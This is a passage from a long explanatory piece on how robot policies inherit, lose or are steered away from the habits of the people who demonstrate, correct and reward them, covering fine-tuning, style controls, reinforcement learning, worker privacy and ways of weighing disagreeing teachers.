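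Another remedy, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + BA,

where B might be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Actions as Language* (2025) credits LoRA with most of the reduction in forgetting in its own models. It isn't a complete solution, though, because Li and colleagues also used LoRA in the sequence that left π0.5 with a 52% success rate.

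*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues the opposite about such models when they learn tasks one after another. How much a robot forgets may well depend on the model, the new data and the ability in question. A café can check its own robot by having it do the same 20 or so ordinary jobs before and after every round of fine-tuning.

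### Choosing from a trained range

A workplace can avoid fine-tuning if the developer has already trained the policy on a range of styles. The user then selects a style through an extra input, much like the style labels used with pooled data, and the weights stay the same. Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024), in *PECAN*, built a version that people can operate with a slider. One part of the network encodes the task in a demonstration, and another encodes the style as a slider position between −1 and 1. A decoder turns the two codes back into a movement. People label a few demonstrations from the extremes of each style, and training places those at the ends of the slider, so the same setting should produce the same style in every task.

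In the first user study, 14 people used a slider to adjust how far a robot arm stayed from their body while it handed over a plate, set down a cup and poured coffee. Eight demonstrations, two of them from the participant, were enough to train each person's version. Participants could preview the movement in simulation for the plate and the cup, but had to set the slider for the coffee from experience. They needed fewer attempts with PECAN than with SeGMA, an earlier method whose slider could have different effects in different tasks, and 11 of the 14 preferred PECAN.

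Nemlekar and colleagues also compared the slider's two-dimensional version with asking people to choose between pairs of movements. Ten participants tried to make a simulated car drive at a given speed and distance from other cars, by clicking on a square or by repeatedly picking the better of two drives. This group's results showed no clear difference between the methods. Ten new participants first practised each method for ten minutes. They needed an average of 2.1 clicks or 3.9 choices, and nine of them preferred clicking.

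This is encouraging but limited evidence about personalisation. The researchers assigned the target styles, so the studies show that people could find a particular style but don't show that they were happier with a robot that used their own. As with parametric bias, the range is fixed, and each new kind of variation needs demonstrations of new extremes. With d kinds of variation, there are 2ᵈ combinations of extremes to demonstrate, or eight for speed, distance and height together. If there are too few demonstrations in between, some slider positions may produce movements that make no sense, so it makes sense to test the whole slider before anyone stands next to the robot.

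Local fine-tuning can weaken this kind of control, according to *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026). Suppose a café's robot can pour at several speeds on request, and the café then fine-tunes its model on demonstrations labelled only "pour the coffee". Nothing in the new data connects the speed of those pours with the old commands. The paper's remedy is to train the model to recognise styles as well as produce them, so that it can label the café's demonstrations before learning from them. Without any local demonstrations, the model followed the requested style 80% and 88% of the time on two new tasks, but it was less good at completing them.

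### Words, comparisons and photographs

Telling the robot what to do differently takes even less work. This changes the request but not the model's weights, so a café manager could add "leave the handles facing out" in a minute. However, the robot may complete the job but ignore the added instruction, as π0.5 mostly did before fine-tuning. *TacStyle* (2026) describes a partial solution for tasks that depend on touch. A language model translates the user's words into a position on a learned range of styles, so "a bit gentler" becomes a setting that the policy can use. People may only have to label a few extremes, such as the gentlest and most forceful movements, but users can only request styles within the learned range.

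Comparisons help when people know what they like but can't describe it. Each choice between two movements provides at most one bit of information. The method in the driving study chose from 176 styles, so singling out one takes at least eight choices (log₂ 176 ≈ 7.5), even if nobody makes a mistake. Participants needed fewer because a near match counted. Sometimes neither option helped. One participant kept seeing cars that were either faster and further apart or slower and closer together, when the target required the opposite combination.

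Photographs work better than words for telling similar objects apart. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) used about five photographs of a person's cup to help a robot find it. When the person asks for "my cup", software compares every cup in view with the photographs and tints the best match red in the camera images. It also changes the request to "the red cup". The robot's policy needs no further training, and following the cup from frame to frame adds about 0.02 seconds to each step.

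On a real arm, with two lookalikes beside each target, the method raised the success rate for selecting the right object from 30%, about what guessing would give, to 80%. Adding a written description of the object instead raised it to only 40% to 45%. With the method, the success rate for picking the object up and putting it somewhere rose from 19% to 59%. About half of the remaining failures happened because the software marked different objects in different camera views. In the other half, the software found the right object but the arm failed. The method teaches the robot which object to use but doesn't change how the robot handles it.

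A robot can also learn what help someone wants by watching them. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the jobs people do themselves with those they hand over. If someone always asks the robot to fetch things from high shelves, then when they ask for help with the laundry, they probably want it to take the shirt off the top of the dryer. In three home scenarios with ten trials each, at least one of the system's top two suggestions was suitable in 29 of the 30 trials. The system took about a minute to produce its suggestions, which is a long time to wait for help with a household task.

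### A hospital laundry with three shifts

Suppose a hospital laundry wants a robot to fold and stack sheets. All its operators fold with the ward label facing out so that porters can read it without unpacking the cart. The night shift makes stacks of 10 instead of 20 because the night porters use smaller carts. Ana, who works nights, also smooths every fold twice. The robot should learn to keep the label facing out and to make smaller stacks at night, but there's no obvious reason for it to learn Ana's smoothing.

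If the laundry fine-tuned a policy on everyone's recordings, it might pick up all three. To find out which is which, engineers can train one version without Ana's recordings and another without anyone from the night shift. They then show each version the situations in Ana's recordings, including the small carts, and check how likely it considers each of her choices. With made-up figures, the result might look like this:

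| Choice | How often Ana makes it | Probability from the policy trained without Ana | Probability from the policy trained without the night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward label facing out | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Stacks of ten | 92% | 94% | 4% |
| Smoothing each fold twice | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Both versions predict the label, so it is a custom of the whole laundry. Only the version that learned from other night workers predicts the small stacks, so they are a custom of the night shift. Neither predicts the smoothing, so it is probably Ana's own. The engineers would repeat the test for each operator and shift. They should use the policy's probabilities rather than the robot's actions, because a policy that has learned two options may still choose the same one nearly every time.

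Someone could measure a simple choice like stack size by counting, so training a policy is more useful for finding habits that nobody thought to list. If the version without Ana predicts most of her movements well but does badly whenever she turns a sheet, an engineer knows to watch the parts of the video where she turns sheets.

The test shows who shares a habit, not whether the habit is worth keeping. Suppose Ana is the only operator who feels each bundle for forgotten needles before unfolding it. Her figures would look like those for her smoothing, but the hospital may want every robot and every person to do this check. All 12 operators might also drag sheets across the table because the controller makes lifting awkward, and the test would classify this as a custom. Someone with the authority to set local rules therefore has to review the list of habits and decide which to keep.

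The laundry can then use different methods for different customs. It can put "stacks of ten" in the request for the night shift, provided the robot reliably follows it. Photographs can identify one cart among several similar ones. Folding needs demonstrations, and Li and colleagues' results suggest recording them at several tables. Demonstrations from the day shifts, which make stacks of 20, are also useful because they show the same work without the night custom.

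The choice of base policy is also worth testing on the workplace's own tasks. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two policies for a robot made by another company, one pre-trained only on data from AgiBot's robot and the other on data from many types of robot. The AgiBot version did better on four of five tasks and had a higher average score, 0.43 against 0.38. But it scored only 0.48 on folding shorts, against 0.65 for the other, so a laundry that chose by the average would have got the policy that was worse at this task.

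### When the staff change

If a third of the laundry's operators leave each year, only about five of the original 12 will remain after two years. The robot will go on folding like the old team until somebody retrains it. This may help if the team had good customs that would otherwise disappear, but new staff could have to work around the preferences of people they never met.

Fine-tuning the current version on the new team's recordings is the quick way to update the robot, but doing this every few months would repeat the sequence that made π0.5 lose so many of its ordinary skills. It seems safer to start from the original base model each time and train on a mixture of old, new and general recordings, leaving out recordings of customs that no longer apply. The laundry would have to keep its old recordings and make sure the developer keeps that model available.

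A new employee also provides a natural version of the test with Ana. If newcomers start turning the labels outward within a few weeks, that is evidence that the practice is a custom of the laundry. But they may be copying the robot. If a robot smooths every sheet twice for a year, half the staff might start doing the same, and Ana's habit would be mistaken for a custom. The laundry should therefore make its first set of recordings before the robot arrives.

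*PARAssist* updates its model of a person's preferences before each request, using only data from the last seven days. This lets it adapt quickly if someone hurts their back and stops lifting heavy baskets, but it would have no data to use for a worker returning from a two-week holiday.

### What local recordings reveal about workers

Data from one workplace expose individual workers more than a large pool of data does. Software can sometimes recognise operators from a second of movement, and in a laundry with 12 employees, colleagues may recognise someone by a habit such as smoothing everything twice. The recordings also show how fast people work and how often they pause. A manager who asked for the recordings to train a robot could later use them to decide whose contract to renew.

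The test for personal habits makes this worse because it requires recording who made each demonstration and lists how each person differs from the rest. The laundry could replace names with codes and have someone outside management keep the key. The engineers could also report only the shared customs, not individual results. Neither measure fully protects anonymity in a small team, where a shift and a distinctive habit may be enough to identify someone.

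Systems that learn by watching can record people who never agreed to train a robot. Aliasghari and Nejat's system stores camera images, locations and activities, and sends some of the images to GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI. In a version for a university reception desk, it also transcribes the receptionist's conversations with students and instructors. Members of the research group played all the roles in that test. In a real hospital, similar equipment could record patients' names or belongings that arrived with the sheets.

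Workers who leave may want their recordings deleted, which is hard to reconcile with keeping old data for retraining. Deleting a file also doesn't remove its influence from a policy already trained on it. To do that, the laundry would have to fine-tune the base policy again without that person's recordings, though this takes far less computation than repeating the original training. The laundry doesn't need to film its staff to teach customs that it can put into words or set with a slider.

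## Whether later practice and correction remove inherited habits

After copying its teachers, a robot can keep learning by practising for a reward, or from a person who watches it work and takes over when it goes wrong. If practice removed everything a robot had copied, companies could worry much less about who records the demonstrations, even if Shao is wrong that robots gain little from copying. Experiments so far suggest that practice removes habits that reduce reward, especially slowness. Other habits may remain, or one of them may replace the rest. Corrections address mistakes, but the person making them may add new habits.

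### What practice does to a copied policy

Reinforcement learning for robots usually starts from a policy that already copies people. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from that policy, so that the robot doesn't lose the skills it has. Let π₀ be the copied policy (here only a symbol, not the multi-task model of the same name). In each situation s, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

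Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with the sum running over all actions a.

Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect after taking action a, including anything that happens later. A swing of the pot that makes a spill slightly more likely therefore has a lower Q. KL measures how far the new policy is from the copied one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution for this type of problem. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, makes log π(a | s) equal to log π₀(a | s) + Q(s, a)/β plus a constant. So

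π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Practice multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. For any two actions a and b, the new odds are the old odds times exp[(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/β]. If a robot has learned to swing the pot to the left nine times in ten, and swinging it to the right would fill the mug equally well, the exponential term is 1 and the robot will still go left nine times in ten, however long it practises.

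Now suppose that the right side is better and earns 1 more, with β at 0.5. The factor is e² ≈ 7.4, so the right side's share rises from 10% to

0.1 × 7.4 / (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 45%.

The robot would still use the worse side in most pours. It would use the right side in 86% of pours with β at 0.25, and in more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. An engineer can get the same effect by repeating the process with the practised policy as the new starting point. Two rounds with β at 0.5 have the same effect as one round at 0.25.

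The penalty also determines how much training reduces a habit that is only slightly wasteful. If a flourish appears in 90% of pours and lowers the reward by 0.01 because it takes extra time, it would still appear in 89.8% of pours with β at 0.5, but would almost disappear with β at 0.001. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this kind of penalty, every action that was possible under the starting policy remains possible, so the flourish would never disappear completely.

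### When the penalty is weak or absent

Without the penalty, the objective does nothing to preserve the inherited proportions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that for language models rewarded for each correct answer, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, including the same answer every time. By the same reasoning, a robot that fills every mug earns the maximum reward whether it goes left in 90% of pours, in half of them or in all of them.

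Training tends to make the mixture narrower. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single outcome comes from maximising expected reward, and that the penalty only pushes back. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot pours from the left 60% of the time and from the right 30%, and spills the other 10%. A good pour earns 1 and a spill 0, so the average reward is 0.9. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each update changes an action's score, the number that the network converts into a probability, in proportion to

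π(a) × (reward of a − average reward).

The left side's score rises twice as fast as the right's (0.06 versus 0.03) although neither side is better, so practice strengthens the majority's habit. Once the spills stop, nothing restores the proportion, and it can drift further by chance.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very simple language models from eight random starting points. In all eight, nearly every output became valid while the variety of outputs collapsed towards zero.

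Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured the same effect in simulated robots. They trained diffusion policies on tasks with several valid solutions, then had them practise using four existing methods. They counted a solution as reliable if it succeeded at least 80% of the time. Each range below spans the four methods' averages.

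| Task | Possible solutions | Success before practice | Success after practice | Reliable solutions after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 32% | 93–100% | 2 |
| Lift | 2 | 14% | 78–100% | 0.7–1 |
| Avoid | 24 | 94% | 98–100% | 1–6.3 |
| Kitchen | 24 | 0% | 56–100% | 0.7–1 |

In Avoid, 20 of the 24 routes had been reliable before practice. The researchers think shorter routes came to dominate because of how the reward worked. In Lift, the copied policy had used both solutions about equally. Three of the four methods raised the success rate to nearly 100% but almost entirely dropped one solution. The fourth kept both but succeeded less often.

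There is little evidence about habits in the order of steps apart from the kitchen task, in which the robot had to complete three subtasks in any order. Three of the methods succeeded in at least 99% of attempts, nearly always with the same sequence. Practice produced a fixed routine even though the reward didn't require one.

Longhini and colleagues preserved more variety by adding a reward for it. A second network predicts from the robot's position which solution it is using, and the robot gets a larger reward when the prediction is right. With this reward, one method kept both ways of lifting at 99% success, and the methods tested kept 7 to 10 of the routes in Avoid. The tests on Reach, Lift and Avoid show that a robot can improve greatly and end up with just one of the habits it inherited. A motion planner supplied the demonstrations for these tasks, so the tests don't show what happens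 to human mannerisms in particular.

Dropping the demonstrations from later training altogether is risky. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a policy that learned by cloning and then practised for reward alone had very low success rates, probably because it strayed from the movements that worked and couldn't recover them. Keeping a cloning term in the objective helped. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), by contrast, a vision-language-action model guided only early practice, and performance often continued to improve after the guidance stopped. A robot may need its teacher mainly at the beginning, though neither result shows which of the teacher's habits remained.

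### Practice on laundry, coffee and boxes

The most detailed test on real robots comes from *π\*0.6*, a 2025 paper by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. In their method, RECAP, the robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Software then labels an action "positive" if it turned out sufficiently better than the network predicted. The policy trains on all the data with these labels, and it is given the label "positive" when the robot is deployed.

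This closely resembles the formula above, but with a threshold in place of the exponential. In its ideal form, it removes actions below the threshold and leaves the rest in their old proportions. A harmless flourish could therefore survive if it takes so little extra time that it stays above the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on two-armed robots. They compared the final policy with several earlier versions, including one fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task:

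- Folding varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts with a limit of 500 seconds. The number of successes per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half.
- Making a double espresso on a commercial machine within 200 seconds. The gains were similar, and success exceeded 90%.
- Assembling, labelling and stacking a cardboard box within 600 seconds. Successes per hour doubled after two rounds of practice, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in.
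- Folding T-shirts and shorts within 200 seconds. Successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts, without any human corrections.

The T-shirt result is the best evidence that practice can remove a slow pace. The policy already succeeded in over 90% of attempts after one round, and the next round mainly made it faster. But the main comparisons are with earlier policies, not with the operators' times, so they don't establish whether the robot became faster than the operators.

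In another test, the researchers laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. They counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can evidently remove a specific unwanted behaviour when the reward counts it as a failure. It is less clear whether the robot had inherited this behaviour, which may have been its own mistake when the shirt started in an awkward position.

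Amin and colleagues measured speed and success. They didn't test whether the practised robot still gripped a sleeve, moved along a path or smoothed the cloth the way one of its operators did.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

Engineers can also change a robot's speed without having it practise the whole task. *VOLT* (2026) points out that operators often work slowly to avoid mistakes, and that a robot may end up even slower. A robot may be able to move safely at a speed no operator attempted, but speeding up every step causes failures in steps that need precision.

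Several methods therefore speed up only part of the job. VOLT uses vision and language models to find the parts of each demonstration that can safely go faster. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) first trains an ordinary policy, then uses how unpredictable its actions are to decide where to speed up. The retrained policies ran up to three times as fast without failing more often, and some succeeded more often than before. *SAIL* (2025) instead adjusts the speed while the robot works. In tests on 12 simulated and real tasks, its largest speedups over the demonstrations were 4 times in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots.

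*SpeedTuning* (2026) separates tempo from other habits by using reinforcement learning to train a second policy that controls only how fast the original one runs. The original policy still chooses the movements, so a left-handed approach to the mug would become faster but stay left-handed.

A team that wants a faster robot still has to decide how fast it should move. Most methods set the speed from the robot's own data or limits. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) criticises these methods for having no outside reference and takes the tempo from videos of people instead. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes it from people using a handheld gripper, who usually move faster than people steering a robot.

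The network learns from both teleoperated and handheld recordings how fast people move along a given piece of path. For a teleoperated demonstration, it then predicts how fast someone with a handheld gripper would cover each two-centimetre piece. Dividing two centimetres by that speed gives a new duration for each piece, which changes the timing of the movement but not its path. This removes the operator's pauses, but the robot will still slow down where people using handheld grippers usually did.

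On a real robot, a policy trained on the retimed recordings stacked cups in 3.50 seconds, while the default policy took 6.02. Both succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter of the handheld recordings succeeded in 9 of 30, so selecting the quickest demonstrations was much less reliable than retiming.

Another result from Moon and colleagues complicates the evidence that robots inherit tempo. They fine-tuned a policy on the fastest recordings in DROID, which were 1.5 times as fast as the collection overall, but the policy ran only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the full collection. Fine-tuning started from a π0.5 policy already adapted to DROID, and the pace of that earlier policy may have carried over. If so, a workplace that fine-tunes a robot on its quickest employee might see only a small gain in speed.

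All these methods replace an operator's tempo with one from another source. In Moon's experiment, the new tempo came from other people, and the engineers chose the median of the predicted speeds as the standard. The researchers measured time, success and smoothness. They did not need to measure whether the operator's route changed, because their method keeps it by design.

### Corrections from people

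A reward can show that something went wrong but not what to do instead, whereas a person can take over when the robot goes wrong and demonstrate the missing movement. In *I3L*, the operator holds a pair of small mechanical arms that move along with the robot. Touching a grip transfers control to the operator, and letting go returns it to the policy. After each round, the researchers retrain the policy on the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far, leaving out what the robot did by itself.

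Corrections improved success much more than extra demonstrations did. Across eight tasks, the starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 demonstrations raised the average by 32.7 percentage points, while adding 100 attempts with corrections raised it by 68.3. When a real robot hung up a mug, the starting policy succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts, compared with 17 after more demonstrations and 23 after corrections.

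Robots can apparently pick up bad habits from their own movements, so leaving those movements out of the training data can be important. In a simulated task with strawberries, a policy trained on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own movements succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for one trained only on demonstrations and corrections. On another simulated task, however, the two approaches were almost level, at 88% and 90%.

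Three operators each trained a robot arm to hang up the mug, supervising 75 attempts apiece. The table shows the share of the time each operator was in control.

| Operator | First round | All three rounds together | Second and third rounds (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

Operator B intervened about twice as much as the others at the start. Afterwards, B intervened about as much as they did, according to estimates that assume every round lasted equally long. By the end, the robot had needed no help in 40% to 55% of each operator's attempts.

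The method therefore seems to work for people with different levels of experience, but the study measured how much they intervened, not what they taught. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a robot picks up its corrector's habits. The first-round figures suggest personal differences. If all three operators began with the same policy, the gap between 16% and 35% must come mostly from the operators or from chance. Operator B may have stepped in sooner or taken longer to finish a correction. Operators must judge when a robot needs help, and someone who dislikes an untidy approach may take over where a more relaxed person would wait.

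Correctors could strongly influence how the robot behaves at the moments when they choose to step in. A mug attempt takes about 23 seconds, and the starting policy for this task had learned from 100 demonstrations. If the operator study used the same starting data and its attempts were about as long, each person's corrections made up only about 8% to 13% of the final training set. But most of those corrections probably came at difficult points, such as lining up the handle with the rack. The robot might then hang the mug the way its corrector did, while still approaching the rack the way its original teachers did.

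The original teachers' other habits are unlikely to change, because their demonstrations stay in the training set and nobody needs to take over from the robot to correct a harmless flourish. A corrector who objected to one could remove it only by stepping in often enough to outweigh those demonstrations, or by asking the engineers to delete them.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts don't correct robots consistently, and that corrections are unlikely to improve subtle things like overall speed. Yet their method labels every correction "positive", regardless of the result, because they found this useful. A corrector's slow or fussy movement can therefore enter the data as "positive", whereas the robot's own movements get that label only if their results are good enough. Judging corrections by their results as well might filter out some of these habits, but it could also discard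 a slow correction that prevented a spill.

### Whoever writes the reward

Practice can replace some of the judgements a robot learned from its teachers, but only with someone else's. In Amin's experiments, the robot loses one point for each step, nothing more for success, and a large number of points for failure. This scoring reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable to save time, even though it looks neutral. If the penalty for failure equals the penalty for 100 extra seconds, a shortcut that saves two seconds is worth taking as long as it raises the risk of failure by less than two percentage points. A careful café worker might not take that risk, especially if failure means spilling hot coffee on a customer.

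The people who label the attempts also influence what the robot learns. Human raters scored each of the company's attempts on several quality measures, and the researchers combined the scores to mark each attempt a success or failure. The collar faces up because the researchers made that a condition of success.

*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) explicitly treats the length of an attempt as a measure of quality, because finishing faster usually indicates a better policy. Its method adds a robot's successful attempts to the demonstrations the robot copies, provided they are no longer than the longest expert demonstration. This is sensible for many factory jobs, but a robot that had copied a nurse's deliberately slow pour could learn to hurry, and its score would improve. To preserve the nurse's pace, someone would have to include the patient's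 comfort in the reward.

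## Whose judgement prevails when teachers disagree

Pooling many people's demonstrations still means choosing between them, because training software needs a rule for how often to use each person's recordings, and any such rule gives some people more influence than others. Robomimic's default rule does this unintentionally. It picks short stretches of movement at random from all the recorded time, so a recording that lasts twice as long counts twice as much. On the Square task, Guo and colleagues found that the slower pair, labelled Worse, supplied 39% of the training sequences when that pair gave a quarter of the demonstrations, 66% when it gave half and 85% when it gave three quarters.

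The rule gives more influence to teachers with longer recordings, whether or not their judgement is better. In a hospital, the longest recordings might come from the most careful nurse or from a novice who keeps dropping things.

### Weighting by recording, person or quality

A company can keep longer recordings from counting for more by having the software pick a recording at random and then pick a stretch within it. Guo and colleagues gave every demonstration equal weight this way. Each group's share of the training then matches its share of the demonstrations.

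Counting every recording equally still favours people who record a lot, so a company might prefer to count every person equally. In HubEgo-100K, the video collection by Amirian and colleagues, the half of contributors who filmed least supplied at most about 21% of the hours, but counting by person would give them half the influence. However, the software would have to repeat their short videos very often, and the policy might memorise a few kitchens. If influence depends on recorded time, no individual has much, since nobody supplied more than 0.22% of the hours.

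Another option is to give more weight to better data. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) trains a reference policy on all the data and then trains a second policy. As the second policy learns, the method shifts weight towards the groups of recordings where that policy's predictions are still worse than the reference policy's. The researchers tried this on Square with robomimic's six operators.

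| Operator | Weight by recorded time | Weight by person | Weight from Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better 1 | 9.6% | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Better 2 | 13.6% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Okay 1 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| Okay 2 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Worse 1 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Worse 2 | 23.7% | 16.7% | 12.7% |

Suppose that Okay 1 and the two Worse operators always approach the nut from the left, while the other three approach from the right. If the slow operators are equally slow throughout the task, the left approach gets 62.4% of the weight by recorded time, 50% if each person counts equally and 42.6% with Re-Mix's weights, so which side has the majority depends on the weighting.

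When the researchers used the learned weights to halve the data, the robot succeeded in 77 of 100 attempts, compared with 53 when they cut it in proportion to recorded time. But the method measures how much a policy can still improve its predictions, which is only loosely related to quality. It gave Worse 1 more weight than either Okay operator. In a larger mixture, it raised one dataset's share from 3.4% to 16.3%, probably because its movements were unusual. Hejna and colleagues say that such increases are not necessarily desirable.

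Engineers have often decided by intuition how much weight to give each dataset in a large collection. According to Hejna and colleagues, the developers of OpenVLA and Octo, another general-purpose policy, chose datasets and weights partly by how interesting they found them. *ProMix* (2026) describes a newer method that learns weights for data grouped by robot or by task. With such methods, a teacher's influence depends on which group their recordings belong to.

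Other methods estimate how expert each teacher is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes some that assume all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they pursue it. This assumption is reasonable when teachers disagree because some are more skilled than others. But if nine nurses pour quickly and a tenth pours slowly because her patients' hands shake, such a method could treat her as the least reliable of the ten.

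### Who is in the pool

Weights only matter for people whose recordings reach the training set. Micro1's contributors live in 71 countries, but that number doesn't show how much footage comes from each. Yang reported in April 2026 that customers' plans affect where suppliers record. Objectways, the data company that employs the towel folders in Karur, has 90% of its customers in the United States. Some of them will pay more for footage from American homes because they expect Americans to be among the first to buy humanoid robots. Ravi Rajalingam, the company's founder, said that variety is important, "but it depends where you are going to place your robots first".

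This makes commercial sense, since kitchens and brooms differ between countries. It also means that people who can afford a robot have more influence on how robots behave. Someone also has to choose whether to spend the same amount on wages in each country or buy the same number of hours. Hourly wages in the US can be three times those in India or Vietnam. At that ratio, a client that spent equally in India and the US would get 75% of its hours from India, compared with 50% if it bought equal hours.

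Only about half the footage that contributors submit to Objectways is usable, according to Rajalingam. If some groups have darker kitchens or cheaper phones, more of their footage may be unusable, but Yang's report has no breakdown by group.

Amirian and colleagues use software that drops recordings in which the hands are mostly out of view. To protect privacy, it also cuts every frame it flags as showing a child, with a five-second margin, and removes footage that shows other people's faces. These are good reasons to delete video, but a parent who cooks with a toddler nearby will probably lose more of it than someone who lives alone. The remaining data may contain few examples of people moving a hot pan out of a child's reach, a kind of caution that a household robot needs.

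Filtering by skill can also exclude people. *SiMDex* (2026) kept about half of its robot recordings, and much of the rest came from operators' early sessions, when mistakes and interruptions were more common. At a centre where many workers leave within weeks, the same policy could remove most of what those workers recorded.

### When majority views conflict

Even if everyone is in the pool and has equal weight, a majority may not have a coherent view for the robot to follow. Suppose three supervisors at a hospital store are training a robot to deliver boxes to the wards. They agree that it should go slowly if the box is fragile and the job can wait, and otherwise at normal speed. They judge one box as follows:

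| Supervisor | Is it fragile? | Can the job wait? | Should the robot go slowly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the robot follows the majority on fragility and the majority on urgency, it will go slowly, although two of the three supervisors think it shouldn't. Nobody has reasoned badly; the conflict arises because A and B form the majority on fragility, A and C form the majority on urgency, and only A belongs to both.

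In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three reject the plan, even though the majority judgement on every condition supports it.

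These conflicts need not be rare. If the supervisors answered the questions about fragility and urgency by tossing coins, the conflict in the table would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Real people's answers are related to one another, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

The training method affects which majority prevails. Behaviour cloning uses only what the supervisors do, and two of the three would move this box at normal speed. If the supervisors instead label boxes as fragile or urgent, and engineers program the agreed rule, the robot will go slowly. Labels also help when circumstances change. If the ward calls to say there is no hurry, B would go slowly too. A robot with separate labels can take the call into account, but one that has only copied B's movements may not have learned that B was hurrying because of the deadline.

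List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all people alike and treats all questions alike. In the table, for example, "it is fragile", "the job can wait" and "don't go slowly" have two supporters each, so a rule that treats people and questions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the supervisors' agreement about when to go slowly, and so does rejecting them, because the robot would then have to go slowly with a box that isn't fragile.

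Groups can still reach consistent decisions, but List and Pettit show that each way of doing so has a cost:

- One person can decide, but then the others' views don't count.
- The group can vote on fragility and urgency and let the speed follow from the answers. Most members may dislike the result, and people may not agree on which questions to vote on.
- The group can act only on judgements that everyone accepts. A robot could then stop and ask whenever the supervisors disagreed, but it might get very little done.
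- The members can discuss the matter until their views form a simple pattern, for example a range from cautious to hurried on every question. With an odd number of people, majority voting then gives the views of the person in the middle. Discussion may not produce such a pattern, though.

For the hospital store, voting on fragility and urgency seems the best of these options. Both questions are partly factual, and patients will suffer if a box breaks or arrives late. The workers in List and Pettit's example have a stronger case for following their shared conclusion, because their own pay and safety are at stake.

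### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations also show only what each teacher likes best. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options and three voting rules produce three different winners. Suppose the voters are porters choosing how to load a cart. Nine prefer to load it by ward, eight to put heavy items in first, and six to put fragile items in first. A robot that copied the most common method would load by ward.

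But if the porters gave two points to their favourite and one to their second choice, putting fragile items first would win with 25 points, ahead of 24 for loading by ward and 20 for putting heavy items first. If they dropped the option with the fewest first choices and transferred its votes to those porters' second choices, putting heavy items first would beat loading by ward by 12 votes to 11. The recordings don't include second choices, so a company that wanted to use either rule would have to ask the porters for them.

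Teachers who will work with the robot may also exaggerate their demonstrations to get the behaviour they want. Suppose one supervisor wants it to move a tray at six centimetres a second, another wants ten, and the robot adopts the average of the speeds they demonstrate. If both demonstrate the speed they want, it moves the tray at eight. If the first demonstrates two and the second still demonstrates ten, it moves the tray at six, as the first supervisor wants.

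In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse mathematically how a robot could combine demonstrations from teachers who disagree. They consider rules that involve no element of chance, and assume that the teachers care much less about the demonstrations than about the robot's later behaviour. They show that only two kinds of rule then give each teacher a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do. One kind limits the robot to two possible courses of action, and the other lets one teacher choose. They also ran a small simulation in which one teacher could respond to another's demonstration. An honest demonstration was the best response when the two wanted similar things, but a misleading one did better when they wanted very different things.

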